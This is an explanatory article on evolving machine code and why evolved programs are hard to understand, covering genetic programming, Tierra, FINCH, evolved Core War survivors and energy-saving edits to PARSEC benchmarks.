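# Evolving machine code, and why evolved programs are hard to understand

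## Machine code and the evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure that keeps a collection of candidate solutions, measures how well each one does at a task, makes altered copies of the better ones and repeats. According to *2019 Evolutionary Algorithms Review* (Sloss and Gustafson, 2019), research on such algorithms goes back more than half a century. One well-known product is an antenna for NASA with a shape that a human designer might never have drawn. The candidates can also be computer programs, in which case the search produces code that no person designed. It either builds the code up from random processor instructions or starts with existing software and keeps random changes that make it faster or reduce its energy use. Such code often does its job well even though nobody, including its makers, can say how it works. This is partly because of the form in which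 processors take their programs and partly because of the search.

### One function in four forms

A program usually begins as source code, text in a language such as C that people write and read. Lattner, in *LLVM*, a chapter on the compiler toolkit of that name, uses a function that adds two whole numbers:

```
unsigned add1(unsigned a, unsigned b) {
  return a+b;
}
```

The word "unsigned" declares a number that cannot be negative, and the programmer chose the names. A compiler translates this text for a particular processor, typically in three phases: a front end reads the source and checks it for errors, an optimiser rewrites it to run faster, and a back end produces the processor's own instructions. In between, the program has an intermediate representation. In LLVM's version, LLVM-IR, the function looks like this:

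```
define i32 @add1(i32 %a, i32 %b) {
  %sum = add i32 %a, %b
  ret i32 %sum
}
```

Here "i32" means a 32-bit integer, so the code no longer records that the numbers were unsigned. Each computation puts its result in a new temporary, marked with a percent sign, and there is no limit on the number of temporaries.

A real processor has no such luxury. It works on registers, which Dive into Systems' *Diving into Assembly* defines as word-sized storage units located directly on the processor; the common Intel design has sixteen for 64-bit data. On Linux the two inputs arrive in the registers rdi and rsi, and the caller expects the sum in eax, the lower half of a third. *Study Notes* (2026), a programmer's record of repeating some published compiler examples, gives the result for a C function of this kind:

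```
8d 04 37    leal (%rdi,%rsi), %eax
c3          retq
```

The right side shows assembly, the instructions written as text. The left side shows the machine code, four bytes in base-sixteen notation (141, 4, 55 and 195 in decimal). The notes use signed numbers where Lattner uses unsigned ones, but the processor adds both the same way. The byte 8d is the opcode, which specifies the operation, and the next two bytes specify the registers. Flipping the last bit of 37 changes it to 36, and the instruction then adds the second input to itself and ignores the first. Flipping the last bit of 8d instead makes the processor try to write to memory at the address a + b, which will usually crash the program.

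The lea instruction above does the addition, although its name stands for "load effective address" and its official purpose is to work out locations in memory. Godbolt (2025) explains in *Addressing the adding situation* that compilers use the addressing hardware for addition because the plain add instruction on this processor overwrites one of its inputs, whereas lea can put the sum in a separate register. With optimisation off, the compiler in *Study Notes* produced eight instructions for the same function and copied both inputs to memory before adding them.

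### What gets lost on the way down

Little of what the programmer wrote is left in those four bytes. The names a and b are gone. The function's name can remain in a table stored beside the instructions, but software makers often strip that table out. The type is gone too, since a register holds bits and, as Dive into Systems points out, doesn't distinguish a whole number from anything else. Even assembly keeps some aids that machine code lacks. In a function shown in Harvard CS 61's course notes, *Assembly*, the compiler marked the target of a jump with the label .L3. In the finished code, the label is gone and the jump goes to an address.

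Larger programs also lose their visible structure when compiled. Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, describe how loops and conditions become branches, and how a data structure appears only as a pattern of memory accesses and offsets. Optimisation obscures the structure further by copying one function into the body of another or by writing out a loop's repetitions in a row. A decompiler works backwards from machine code to something like source code. They explain that compilation discards so much that a decompiler usually can't recover the original and has to build a new version from what remains. According to *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026), a conventional decompiler prints C-like text with invented names such as uVar1, placeholder types such as undefined4, and many jumps.

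Compilation loses more than names. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call it a many-to-one process, meaning that different source programs can produce the same machine code. Lattner's chapter has a second, roundabout addition function, which takes one from a, adds one to b and calls itself again until a reaches zero. In *You can't fool the optimiser*, Godbolt gives a handful of such routines, one of them recursive, to a compiler for ARM processors. It turns each into a single add instruction, so someone reading the machine code can't tell which routine the programmer wrote.

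An analyst of compiled code, though, is at least looking for something that once existed, because a person had a purpose for each variable. Code that a search has assembled directly from machine instructions never had names or comments, so there is no original source to recover. Evolved code can be hard to understand even in a higher-level notation. Sloss and Gustafson note that evolutionary searches can produce C, Python, assembly or LLVM-IR, and *New Evolutionary Computation Models and their Applications to Machine Learning* (2021) prints a sample program of the kind that such searches handle, in something close to C. Each line is readable, but the variables are named only v[0] to v[7], one line stores a product in v[6] that the next line overwrites, and nothing in the program indicates what it is for.

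### The loop

Evolutionary search over programs is called genetic programming. As Langdon et al. (2008) outline in *Genetic Programming*, it starts with a population of programs built at random from the available instructions. The computer then runs each program, and a fitness function scores the outcome, for instance by the number of wrong answers on a set of tests or by the running time. This evaluation normally takes most of the computing time.

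Selection then determines which programs have descendants. A common method is the tournament, which draws a few programs at random and picks the one with the best score. The randomness is deliberate, and *Flowchart (Executional Steps) of Genetic Programming* stresses that even programs known to be unfit receive some trials, so that the search is not purely greedy. A greedy search would tend to stop at the first program that no small change can improve, even if larger changes could lead to a much better one.

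New programs are made from the selected ones, called parents. Crossover joins pieces from two parents. *Reinforced Linear Genetic Programming* (2026), which works on plain lists of instructions, copies both parents, picks a random stretch in each, swaps the stretches and keeps one of the resulting children at random. Mutation makes a small random change to one program. It may alter a single operation or register within an instruction, or insert or delete a whole instruction. The 2026 algorithm draws a random instruction and copies each of its three parts (operation, source and target) into an existing instruction with probability one half, so at least one mutation in eight changes nothing.

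The last step is replacement. Some searches build an entirely new population each time, while others, called steady-state, replace only a few programs at a time. *A Probabilistic Linear Genetic Programming with Stochastic Context-Free Grammar* (2017) replaces the tournament's loser with a copy of the winner and mutates the original winner. Many searches also carry their best programs over unchanged so that they aren't lost by chance. The loop then returns to evaluation and repeats until a program scores well enough or time runs out, without anyone or any part of the procedure needing to know what an instruction is for.

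### One generation by hand

The programs, tests and scores in this example are invented. The task is to compute x² + x. Each program has three instructions and three registers. Register r1 starts with the input x, r0 and r2 start at zero, and the final value of r0 is the program's answer. The tests are x = 1, 2 and 3, for which the right answers are 2, 6 and 12. The fitness score is the total error over the three tests, so lower is better.

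| Program | Instructions | Answer | Outputs | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | r2 = r1 × r1; r0 = r2 + r0; r1 = r0 + r1 | x² | 1, 4, 9 | 6 |
| B | r2 = r1 − r1; r0 = r2 × r1; r0 = r0 + r2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 20 |
| C | r2 = r1 + r1; r0 = r2 + r1; r2 = r0 × r1 | 3x | 3, 6, 9 | 4 |
| D | r0 = r1 × r1; r0 = r0 × r1; r2 = r0 − r1 | x³ | 1, 8, 27 | 18 |

Suppose the first tournament draws A and D, and the second draws B and C. A and C win. Crossover exchanges their first instructions, which gives two children:

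```
E:  r2 = r1 × r1;  r0 = r2 + r1;  r2 = r0 × r1
F:  r2 = r1 + r1;  r0 = r2 + r0;  r1 = r0 + r1
```

E computes x² + x and scores 0. F computes 2x and would score 8, worse than either parent. Mutation then changes the target of F's last instruction from r1 to r0. The instruction previously had no effect on the answer, but now it adds x to it, so F computes 3x and its score improves to 4. The children replace B and D, and the average error of the population drops from 12 to 3.5.

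The example is set up to succeed in one round, while a real search may need a great many. But E arises in a fairly typical way. Its second instruction comes from C, where it turned 2x into 3x, and in E it turns x² into x² + x. E also still has a third instruction whose result is never read, because the score depends only on r0.

### A random start or a working one

The searches so far started from random programs. When the same loop starts from a program that already works, it is called genetic improvement. The usual aim is to repair a fault or reduce resource use, such as running time or, in some searches on assembly, energy. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) describes the candidates as patches, each a sequence of edits to the original program. If the search starts from E and the score counts instructions as well as errors, a patch that deletes the third instruction is an improvement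 because it makes the program a third shorter without changing its answers.

One difficulty with starting evolution from a working program is that most changes make it worse. *A Search for Improved Performance in Regular Expressions* (2017) describes such a program as a local optimum that evolution has to escape. The same paper reports, from earlier work, that a few modifications can often bring most of the saving in running time, and that removing redundant work is among the most effective of them. This makes the result easier to explain, because people can start from the original program, which somebody presumably understood, and examine each edit, whereas a program evolved from random instructions has no such original.

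### What it means to understand a program

To say that nobody understands an evolved program is ambiguous, because "understanding" can mean at least three things here.

The most modest kind of understanding is being able to predict the output for a given input. For E, this takes a moment with pencil and paper. It is possible in principle for any complete listing, since the processor's manual defines the effect of every instruction. But for a long program, the person is only carrying out the processor's steps slowly by hand, and learns one answer at a time.

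A second meaning is functional decomposition, which explains a program by dividing it into parts and describing the job of each. In E, the first instruction squares the input, the second adds the input to the square, and the third is idle. An instruction's name is not enough to identify its job. The lea in the compiled addition performs the addition, despite its name, and C's second instruction took on a different job when it moved into E. In the case of lea, however, a compiler engineer chose the instruction and can explain why.

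One may also want to know why the whole program is correct, which requires an argument that covers every input. For E, the argument is one line of algebra, provided the result fits in the register. Passing the tests doesn't prove correctness, since a program that computed x² + x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) would pass all three tests above but return 26 instead of 20 for x = 4. Testing every input is rarely practical. Even the small addition function has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, which would take more than five hundred years to test at a billion tests a second.

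In practice, someone can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. Program D is easy to decompose (it squares the input and multiplies by the input once more), but it is wrong. A mechanical proof that an evolved program agrees with a trusted original on every input would justify relying on it, but might not show what any group of its instructions is for. People who call an evolved program incomprehensible can usually predict it well enough, if only by running it, but they lack the decomposition or the argument for correctness. Whether every evolved program has a decomposition short enough to be useful is disputed.

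## Generating machine code from random instructions

In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, tried to get a computer to work out its own programs. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he worked at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, where he used an IBM 704 to simulate a simpler machine he had designed, called Herman. A "teacher" routine checked whether Herman had succeeded, and a "learner" routine altered its program. Friedberg published the method in January 1958 in *A Learning Machine*.

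Herman's program had 64 numbered locations with one instruction in each. A typical task was to combine two stored bits with logical AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1, and put the result in an assigned place. The learner tried many programs and kept a record of the instructions that might occupy each location. It then favoured the instruction that had most often been present when a program succeeded. Unlike genetic programming, which grades whole programs, this method graded each instruction separately.

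The machine solved a few very easy problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than drawing whole programs at random would be expected to take. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that he was not satisfied with how the machine had succeeded. He thought he was about as close to his goal as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb had been to radio.

The main difficulty was deciding which instructions deserved credit. As in the previous section's worked example, an instruction's contribution depends on the instructions around it, so a tally for a single instruction mixes its useful and useless appearances. Credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, but Friedberg's scheme could not record groups. It also changed one instruction at a time and counted only complete success. Almost every program that differs from a failing one by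 a single instruction also fails, so the tallies gathered little useful information.

The same arithmetic explains why easy tasks did not lead to harder ones. Suppose a random program does one small task correctly once in 300,000 attempts. If a larger task needs two such pieces, and only completing both counts as a success, the chance falls to about one in 90 billion.

In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) modified the procedure, compared it with versions that did not score instructions, and concluded that scoring could help. The results only weakly support the method, because even the improved machines were still slightly slower than chance, and the changes may have helped mainly by making the search take larger and more random steps. They had more success when they split a problem into parts and handled them in order of difficulty, but that did not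 depend on scoring individual instructions.

### Machine code as an array of numbers

Later searches over machine code no longer graded instructions separately. Nordin (1994), in *A Compiling Genetic Programming System that Directly Manipulates the Machine Code*, applied the evolutionary loop to the processor's own instructions, with small tournaments and steady-state replacement. Most genetic programming at the time relied on an interpreter, a program that reads, decodes and carries out each step of a candidate. An interpreter can need dozens of machine instructions to carry out a single evolved addition, and the search repeats this extra work for every candidate on every test. Nordin's candidates were already machine code, so the processor ran them directly.

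Nordin, in his patent *Computer implemented machine learning method and system*, describes how this works. Each candidate is a complete function with four parts:

```
header | evolved instructions | footer | return
```

The header does the setup a function needs on entry, the footer does the cleanup it needs on exit, and the return instruction returns control to the program that called it. Crossover and mutation may change only the evolved instructions. If a mutation changed the return instruction, such as the byte c3 at the end of the compiled addition in the previous section, the processor would continue into whatever came next in memory.

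A controlling program, written in C, stores each candidate as an array of integers. It alters a candidate by treating the array as numbers. To run the candidate, it uses a type cast to treat the array's address as the address of a function, then calls that function without any translation step.

Nordin did most of the development on Sun computers, where every instruction is 32 bits long and so fills exactly one integer. Crossover that cuts only between integers can't split an instruction. The patent also covers finer exchanges, in which two instructions swap only their operations or only their operands. The system restricts these swaps so that the result is still a valid instruction. On Intel processors, however, instructions differ in length. The addition took three bytes and the return took one, so a cut at fixed intervals could land in the middle of an instruction.

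Evolving flat lists of instructions like these is usually called linear genetic programming, to distinguish it from the older practice of evolving tree-shaped programs. Nordin's test problem was to decide from spelling alone whether a Swedish word was a noun. The evolved code classified words as well as a neural network did, and he reports that it took less than a two-hundredth of the training time, classified words 500 times faster and needed at most a tenth of the memory. These figures compare machine code with one neural network of the early 1990s, so they don't measure the benefit of removing the interpreter. Nordin describes the improvement over a conventional interpreted system as "a magnitude of three", which could mean a factor of three or a thousand.

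### An instruction set made for mutation

A program can consist entirely of valid instructions and still do nothing useful. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the biologist Thomas Ray calls the machine languages of real computers brittle, meaning that only a vanishingly small share of possible programs work and that nearly any mutation produces one that doesn't. He thought these languages might not support significant evolution at all, so he invented Tierra, a computer that existed only in simulation and had a machine language designed to withstand mutation.

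The first change was to shrink the instruction set. A real processor may have few operations, but most of its instructions also contain numbers, such as constants or memory addresses, and a mutation can change those too. Ray therefore counts 2³² possible instructions for a machine with 32-bit instructions. Tierra has only 32, because none of them contains a number. A program that needs the number 5, which is 101 in binary, has to build it in a register by flipping the lowest bit to get 1, shifting left twice to get 100, and flipping the lowest bit again. With five bits per instruction, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible programs of 80 instructions, against 2²⁵⁶⁰ on a machine with 32-bit instructions. Both numbers are far too large to search, but a random change in Tierra can go wrong in far fewer ways.

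Ray also changed how jumps find their targets. In ordinary machine code, a jump goes to a numerical address or a fixed distance, so inserting one instruction can send it to the wrong place. A Tierran jump carries a short pattern made from two kinds of do-nothing instruction. The simulated processor searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern and continues from there. If the jump's pattern is 0001, the target is 1110. Code can therefore shift in memory without breaking the jump. If the processor finds no match, it ignores the jump and sets an error flag instead of crashing.

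Ray started Tierra with an 80-instruction program that did nothing but copy itself, rather than with random instructions. He put this ancestor into a memory of about 60,000 bytes. The system has no fitness function. Programs leave more descendants if they copy themselves faster or get more processor time and space, and the simulator introduces occasional errors.

Tens of thousands of self-copying variants descended from that one ancestor. Some were parasites, which exploited other programs to reproduce. They could do this because a jump goes to the nearest matching pattern, which may lie in a neighbour's code. Programs immune to the parasites then evolved, followed by parasites that got round the immunity. Ray also reports that evolution made the copying algorithm 5.75 times more efficient within a few hours, and that some programs evolved to write out a loop's repetitions in a row, as optimising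 compilers do.

A program that copies itself well inside a simulated computer has little use outside it, though Ray hoped that people might one day insert pieces of application code into such programs and evolve them. Nordin's success with real instructions doesn't refute the claim that machine code is brittle, because his system permitted only valid instructions and still gave a score to faulty candidates that classified some words correctly. In Tierra, a program that can't copy itself usually leaves no descendants, even if it comes close.

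### Checking each cut in Java bytecode

A less drastic alternative to inventing a machine is to use an existing one whose rules a program can check in advance. Java compilers normally produce bytecode, a compact instruction language for a software processor called the Java virtual machine. Bytecode keeps more information from the source program than ordinary machine code does, including the types of values, and the virtual machine will not run code that misuses those types. *Flight of the FINCH through the Java Wilderness* (Orlov and Sipper, 2011) describes FINCH, a system that evolves bytecode.

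FINCH picks a stretch of instructions in each parent and checks whether one can replace the other. The replacement must take the right types of value from the virtual machine's stack, a temporary store for intermediate results, and leave the right types behind. It must not read a variable that might have no value yet, and its jumps must still be valid. If the check fails, FINCH picks again, typically 16 to 24 times in one experiment.

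Orlov and Sipper illustrate the check with a function that computes factorials by calling itself. Crossover can replace the inner call with an instruction that fetches the variable holding the answer so far, because both leave one integer on the stack. But it cannot replace the multiplication with a function call, although both take two values and leave one, because one of the call's values must be an object. The permitted change produces a function that returns n instead of n factorial when n is positive. The check therefore ensures that the code runs, but fitness evaluation is needed to determine whether it computes anything useful.

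Like Tierra, FINCH needs a program to start from, but that program can be very bad. For one task, the two researchers copied the worst program from the first generation of an earlier experiment, and within 51 generations FINCH turned it into a function that computes x⁴ + x³ + x² + x in 99 of 100 runs. FINCH evolved a program to sum a list of numbers in 77 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on how the starting program represented the list. It did much worse at steering a simulated ant along a broken trail of food, succeeding in 2 per cent of runs with a population of 500. Raising the population to 10,000, roughly doubling the number of generations and dropping the reward for short programs increased the success rate only to 35 per cent.

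They describe the results as human-readable Java. One solution for the polynomial, with the type conversions removed, amounts to this:

```
d = x;
d = d;  d = d;
d1 = exp(d - d);
return x * (x * (d*d + d) + d) + d;
```

Anyone who knows a little algebra can explain this program completely. Multiplying out the last line confirms that it computes the whole answer by itself. The second line assigns d to itself twice, and the third calculates a 1 that the program never uses.

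Part of that readability, however, came from a decompiler and manual edits. FINCH evolves bytecode, which the decompiler turns into Java, and Orlov and Sipper corrected or restored variable names in several of the listings they print. In another solution to the same problem, the bytecode was correct, but the decompiler put an assignment in the wrong order because the bytecode did not follow the conventions of ordinary compilers.

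Their most impressive example separates the points of two intertwined spirals. After manual simplification, one evolved program depends on the sign of a single expression:

sin((9/4)π²√(x² + y²) − arctan(y/x))

An earlier solution by John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, had 11 conditions and 22 constants. The new one is elegant partly because Orlov and Sipper included trigonometric functions in the starting program, expecting a good solution to use angles and distances from the centre. Only 10 per cent of runs succeeded, but the solutions they produced captured the spirals and not just the 194 training points. When Orlov and Sipper retested ten of them on denser sets of points, seven made no errors and the other three averaged 99 per cent accuracy.

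### Programs that fight

Tierra and FINCH each rely on a virtual machine on which programs evolve more easily than on ordinary hardware. In *Evolving Assembly Code in an Adversarial Environment* (2024), Maliukov, Weiss and colleagues returned to an ordinary processor's instructions and started from random programs. They evolved programs for CodeGuru Xtreme, a yearly contest for high-school students based on Core War, a programming game from 1984. Contestants write programs called survivors in assembly for the Intel 8086. The game loads the survivors at random places in a shared memory of 64 kilobytes, and the survivors take turns executing one instruction each. A survivor is eliminated if it executes an illegal instruction, perhaps because an opponent has overwritten part of its code, or tries to access memory outside the permitted area. The last one running wins. Each program can be at most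 512 bytes long, and a contestant normally enters a pair that competes as a team.

The search builds each program from a grammar, a set of rules for how code may be put together. One rule permits a two-input operation, such as an addition, followed by a register and then another register, a constant or an address. Other rules create a jump together with the label it goes to. Each program is therefore a tree, and crossover swaps branches of the same kind between trees, so the offspring are also legal assembly.

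Such legality has limits, and one of the winning programs shows them nicely. The grammar lets a program include raw data among its instructions. Stored low byte first, the data word 0x144 becomes the bytes 44 and 01, and the processor, which can't tell data from code, tries to execute them:

```
As written:
44 01        1E          80 DA 34        D3 F8
data         push ds     sbb dl, 0x34    sar ax, cl

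As executed:
44           01 1E 80 DA          34 D3           F8
inc sp       add [0xDA80], bx     xor al, 0xD3    clc
```

On the 8086, the byte 44 is a complete instruction, while 01 begins an addition that uses the next three bytes to specify its operands, which shifts the boundaries of every later instruction. The program that runs adds a register to the contents of memory address DA80. This operation appears nowhere in the assembly text, so anyone who wants to understand the program has to work from the bytes.

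The fitness function differs sharply from Friedberg's all-or-nothing test. After 200 battles against one human-written survivor, a candidate receives

f = 2 × score + 0.2 × lifetime + 0.3 × bytes written + 0.1 × writing rate − 0.00001 × size.

Each battle is worth one point, split equally if both sides survive, and the score is the average won per battle. Lifetime and bytes written enter as a tenth of the logarithm of their averages, so surviving ten times longer adds only 0.02 to f, compared with 2 for winning every battle. That small difference still lets the search favour a program that loses slowly over one that loses at once. Maliukov and colleagues gave writing a larger weight than survival because their populations often evolved to stay alive without extra reward, but seldom evolved to write widely. The last term mildly penalises bloat, which is growth in size without a gain in fitness.

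The team ran populations of 192 programs for up to 2,000 generations, ten times against each of 18 past winners. One run took about two days on 64 processors. The evolved programs averaged more than half a point per battle against 14 of the 18. Adding ready-made random-number routines to the grammar was not enough to beat the other four, so the team also had crossover and mutation produce five versions of each offspring and kept the one that a statistical model predicted to be fittest. With both additions, average scores against those four rose to between 0.8 and 1.

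The team evolved a separate program for each opponent and tested it against that same opponent, so the results don't establish that any of the programs could win the contest. But Ray's doubts about real instruction sets were too strong, at least when the grammar excludes most nonsense code and the fitness function rewards partial success.

The researchers also read the winning programs and could explain quite a lot about them. Zorg, the 2012 champion, stores code that it needs later at memory address zero. Within about 100 generations, the search had found programs that write to the address held in register di, which happens to contain zero. This destroys the stored code, and the evolved program wins about 70 per cent of the battles. The researchers identified the decisive instruction and why it matters, but did not explain what most of the shifts and rotations around it do.

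In other cases they explained a strategy from a picture of the memory. Many evolved programs write one byte in every 256, whereas human-written survivors usually write consecutive bytes. When the memory is drawn as a square with 256 bytes in each row, the evolved programs' writes fill columns. An opponent that uses its full 512 bytes occupies two places in every column, so 256 writes down any column are certain to hit it. Writing consecutive bytes from an unlucky starting point could take about 65,000 writes to hit it. A human contestant could use this idea without copying any evolved instructions.

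Some of the programs' history remained unclear even with all the code available. In several of the best programs, the added random-number routine sits where the processor never reaches it, or runs only once. Maliukov and colleagues believe the routine still helped the programs evolve. They may be right, but the finished programs aren't enough to confirm it, because whatever the routine did for their ancestors has left no visible trace in how the programs fight.

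### How large the programs get

Programs produced this way are small. Friedberg's had 64 instructions for tasks on one or two bits. Orlov and Sipper's polynomial and list-summing solutions are single functions of about a dozen lines or fewer. In the CodeGuru winners that Maliukov and colleagues print, each half of the team has at most about fifteen instructions, far fewer than 512 bytes would allow. They note that sometimes only a small part of a long evolved program is used.

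When a task needs several parts that work together, researchers have usually supplied some of them or restricted the problem. Maliukov and colleagues describe earlier work on small Arduino controllers in which evolution generated about 73 per cent of a program and people wrote the rest, including the main routine. Another group evolved driver routines without jumps, to avoid endless loops. A search for a one-bit adder in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, succeeded in about 5.7 per cent of cases despite strong guidance.

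Faster processors help, but only up to a point. Nordin's method makes each trial faster, and the CodeGuru team's statistical model saved about 30 per cent of the running time. Neither helps much if a program scores nothing until several separate pieces are in place, because each additional piece multiplies the number of trials needed. A fitness function can reward the intermediate steps, as the one for CodeGuru does, but someone has to know what those steps are. Maliukov and colleagues regard improving existing code as the easier task, because the search space is much smaller.

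## Improving compiled programs by random edits

A search that starts from compiled code has to find savings that the compiler missed. In *Post-compiler Software Optimization for Reducing Energy*, Schulte, Dorn and colleagues (2014) used an evolutionary search, the Genetic Optimization Algorithm (GOA), to reduce the electricity that programs use. GOA worked on the assembly code of eight existing programs, the longest of which had almost a million lines. The evolved versions used 20 per cent less energy, averaged over the eight programs and two computers, than the best versions the team could get from the compiler's own settings.

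Lacomis, Dorn and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, give several reasons in *Automatically Reducing Energy Consumption of Software* for editing assembly rather than source code. The search keeps the improvements the compiler has already made and doesn't have to repeat the slow part of compilation for every candidate. Assembly also has fewer grammatical rules to break than a language such as C, and the same search can handle programs from any language that compiles to assembly.

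### A program as a list of lines

GOA takes a program as a single assembly file and stores it as an array of lines. A mutation copies a line to another place, deletes a line, or swaps two lines. It never changes anything inside a line, so unlike Nordin's system, it can't create an instruction or a constant that the program doesn't already contain. Schulte and colleagues accept this limit because most useful instructions already occur somewhere in a large program.

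Crossover replaces a random stretch of one parent with the lines at the same positions in the other, such as lines 101 to 200.

The population starts as 512 copies of the original program. The search is steady-state and uses tournaments of two to choose parents and to decide which program to discard. It uses crossover with probability two-thirds and mutates every new program before testing it. The search ends after 262,144 evaluations. For most of the programs this took 16 hours or less with twelve threads on a server, which allows each thread about 2.6 seconds per evaluation.

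The search can try only a small sample of the possible edits. Swaptions, a program that prices financial contracts, has 61,134 lines of assembly, so there are about 3.7 billion ways to copy one line to another place. The search can evaluate fewer than one in 14,000 of these, and combining edits adds many more possibilities. It therefore depends on useful changes being fairly common, or on several different changes achieving the same saving. It also depends on many random edits doing no harm. In earlier work by members of the team, over 30 per cent of mutated programs still passed their tests.

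The original program supplies the right answers for those tests, so nobody has to write them down. A variant that fails even one test receives a heavy penalty and soon leaves the population. Among the variants that pass, the fitness function gives the best scores to those that are expected to use the least energy.

### Estimating energy

Measuring the electricity used by each variant would have been slow, so Schulte and colleagues estimated it. Processors have built-in counters for events such as executed instructions and cache misses. The cache is a small, fast memory on the processor, and a miss means that the processor has to fetch data from elsewhere. The estimate, with all event counts taken per clock cycle, is:

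power = C₀ + C₁ × instructions + C₂ × floating-point operations + C₃ × cache accesses + C₄ × cache misses

energy = power × running time

The team found the constants by running many programs on each machine, measuring power at the wall socket, and fitting the equation to the readings. C₀, the power the machine draws whatever the program does, was about 32 watts on a four-core Intel desktop and 395 watts on a 48-core AMD server. A program therefore saves energy mostly by finishing sooner, and in most of the benchmarks the savings in energy and running time were close.

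Some of the other constants make little physical sense. On the AMD machine, C₁ and C₄ are negative, which implies that executing more instructions or missing the cache more often reduces the power. A fitted equation can still predict well with such constants, and this one was off by 7 per cent on average. But evolutionary search tends to produce unusual programs, and the equation may fit those much less well. Dorn, Lacomis and colleagues used the same kind of model in *Automatically Exploring Tradeoffs Between Software Output Fidelity and Energy Costs*. For a variant they found of one benchmark, freqmine, the model predicted a saving of over 70 per cent, but the real saving was 2 per cent.

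Schulte and colleagues guarded their published figures against such errors by measuring the final programs with a wall-socket meter. For a successor, PowerGAUGE, Dorn and colleagues built meters fast enough to use during the search. They also had to run every test on the same processor core, because on one machine the same program used 0.4 joules more on one core than on another, twice the usual variation between runs on a single core.

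### Removing unnecessary edits

By the end of a search, the best program has usually accumulated edits that contribute nothing. GOA removes them by delta debugging, a method Andreas Zeller devised to find which of many changes caused a program to fail. GOA lists the differences between the original and evolved programs as inserted and deleted lines, then searches for a smaller set that gives the same fitness.

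Suppose there are eight edits and the saving needs both the third and the sixth. The method tests each half of the list, and neither is enough. It then divides the list into quarters and leaves out one quarter at a time. Edits 1 and 2 can go, and so can 7 and 8, but leaving out either middle pair loses the saving. Leaving out the remaining four edits one at a time eliminates 4 and 5.

The result is a set of edits from which no single edit can be removed without losing some of the improvement. It may not be the smallest possible set, because two edits that compensate for each other may both be unnecessary even though neither can be removed alone. Noisy measurements make it harder to tell whether an edit matters, so Dorn and colleagues measured each candidate set at least 25 times and used a statistical test to compare it with the full set.

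Minimisation makes the result shorter and safer. An edit to code that the tests never reach does not affect the score, so the search may keep it even if it would break something for a real user. Delta debugging drops such edits. Schulte and colleagues mention that their programs typically did better on held-out tests after minimisation, although they call this evidence anecdotal.

### Eight benchmarks

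The eight programs come from PARSEC, a widely used benchmark collection. The search used small inputs. The team then generated 100 held-out tests for each program, mostly by choosing random combinations of its command-line options, and compared the evolved program's output with the original's. The table shows the number of edits left after minimisation, the energy saving measured on the search inputs, and the share of held-out tests passed.

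| Program | Task | Edits, AMD / Intel | Energy saved, AMD / Intel | Held-out tests passed, AMD / Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blackscholes | financial modelling | 120 / 3 | 92.1% / 85.5% | 100% / 100% |
| bodytrack | tracking people in video | 19,656 / 3 | 0% / 0% | 92% / 100% |
| ferret | image search | 11 / 1 | 1.6% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| fluidanimate | simulating fluids | 27 / 51 | 10.2% / 0% | 6% / 31% |
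| freqmine | finding frequent combinations in data | 14 / 54 | 3.2% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| swaptions | pricing portfolios | 141 / 6 | 42.5% / 34.4% | 100% / 100% |
| vips | transforming images | 57 / 66 | 21.7% / 20.3% | 100% / 100% |
| x264 | encoding video | 34 / 2 | 8.3% / 0% | 27% / 100% |

Much of the 20 per cent average comes from blackscholes. The other seven programs average about 10 per cent across both machines. On Intel, five of the eight programs didn't improve at all. In most cases the savings carried over to larger inputs, where they averaged 22 per cent, apparently because a program with more data spends more of its time in the inner loops that the edits had improved.

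Several evolved programs could no longer do everything the originals could. The AMD version of x264 handled every held-out video but failed with some option settings. Fluidanimate failed when its input was changed in many ways, including in size. Bodytrack on AMD failed 8 per cent of its tests. Vips on Intel passed all 100 generated tests but produced different output from the original on PARSEC's larger inputs, so passing the held-out tests didn't guarantee that a program would match the original on other inputs.

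The strangest entry is bodytrack on AMD, with 19,656 edits and no measured saving. Delta debugging had kept the edits because the energy model still predicted an improvement. Their only benefit was to lower the model's inaccurate estimate, so studying the program's behaviour would not reveal their purpose.

### A loop, an address and a cache

GOA achieved the large saving in blackscholes by skipping repeated work. The program calculates so quickly that the benchmark includes an extra loop to repeat the same work many times. On Intel, deleting one subtraction instruction stopped the loop from repeating. On AMD, the search inserted a line of data containing a memory address, and the processor executed the bytes of that address as an instruction, which happened to be a jump out of the loop. Similar accidents occurred in the CodeGuru programs of the previous section. They are likely on these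 processors because a large share of random byte sequences are valid instructions.

The search removed a redundant loop, which is impressive because nothing in the search represented the idea of one. But this saving, the largest in the table, is weak evidence of how much energy ordinary software wastes, because somebody had added the loop on purpose to make the benchmark run longer.

Swaptions is much harder to explain. Schulte and colleagues believe that its 42 per cent saving on AMD came mostly from better branch prediction. When a processor reaches a conditional jump, it predicts which way the jump will go and continues working before the outcome is known. If the prediction is wrong, it must discard that work. It bases its predictions on a table of past behaviour, and may use the jump's address to choose the entry.

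A simplified predictor with 1,024 entries shows why position matters. Suppose it selects the entry for each jump by taking the remainder after dividing the jump's address by 1,024. Jumps at addresses 5,000 and 6,024 then share entry 904. If one nearly always jumps and the other almost never does, sharing an entry makes the predictions for both less accurate. Inserting a single byte of unused data between them moves the second to address 6,025, which uses entry 905. The program does the same calculation, but the processor predicts the jumps more accurately.

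Many of the edits in swaptions inserted or deleted lines of data, which shifted all the code that followed. The team found that no single edit or small group of edits accounted for the saving. Even after minimisation, 141 edits remained, scattered through the program. We can say what they achieve together, but describing what one edit does would require listing the addresses of the jumps it moves and the state of the branch predictor. More generally, Schulte and colleagues noticed that minimised optimisations often did not change the instructions that the tests executed. They suspect that these edits work by moving code or changing data.

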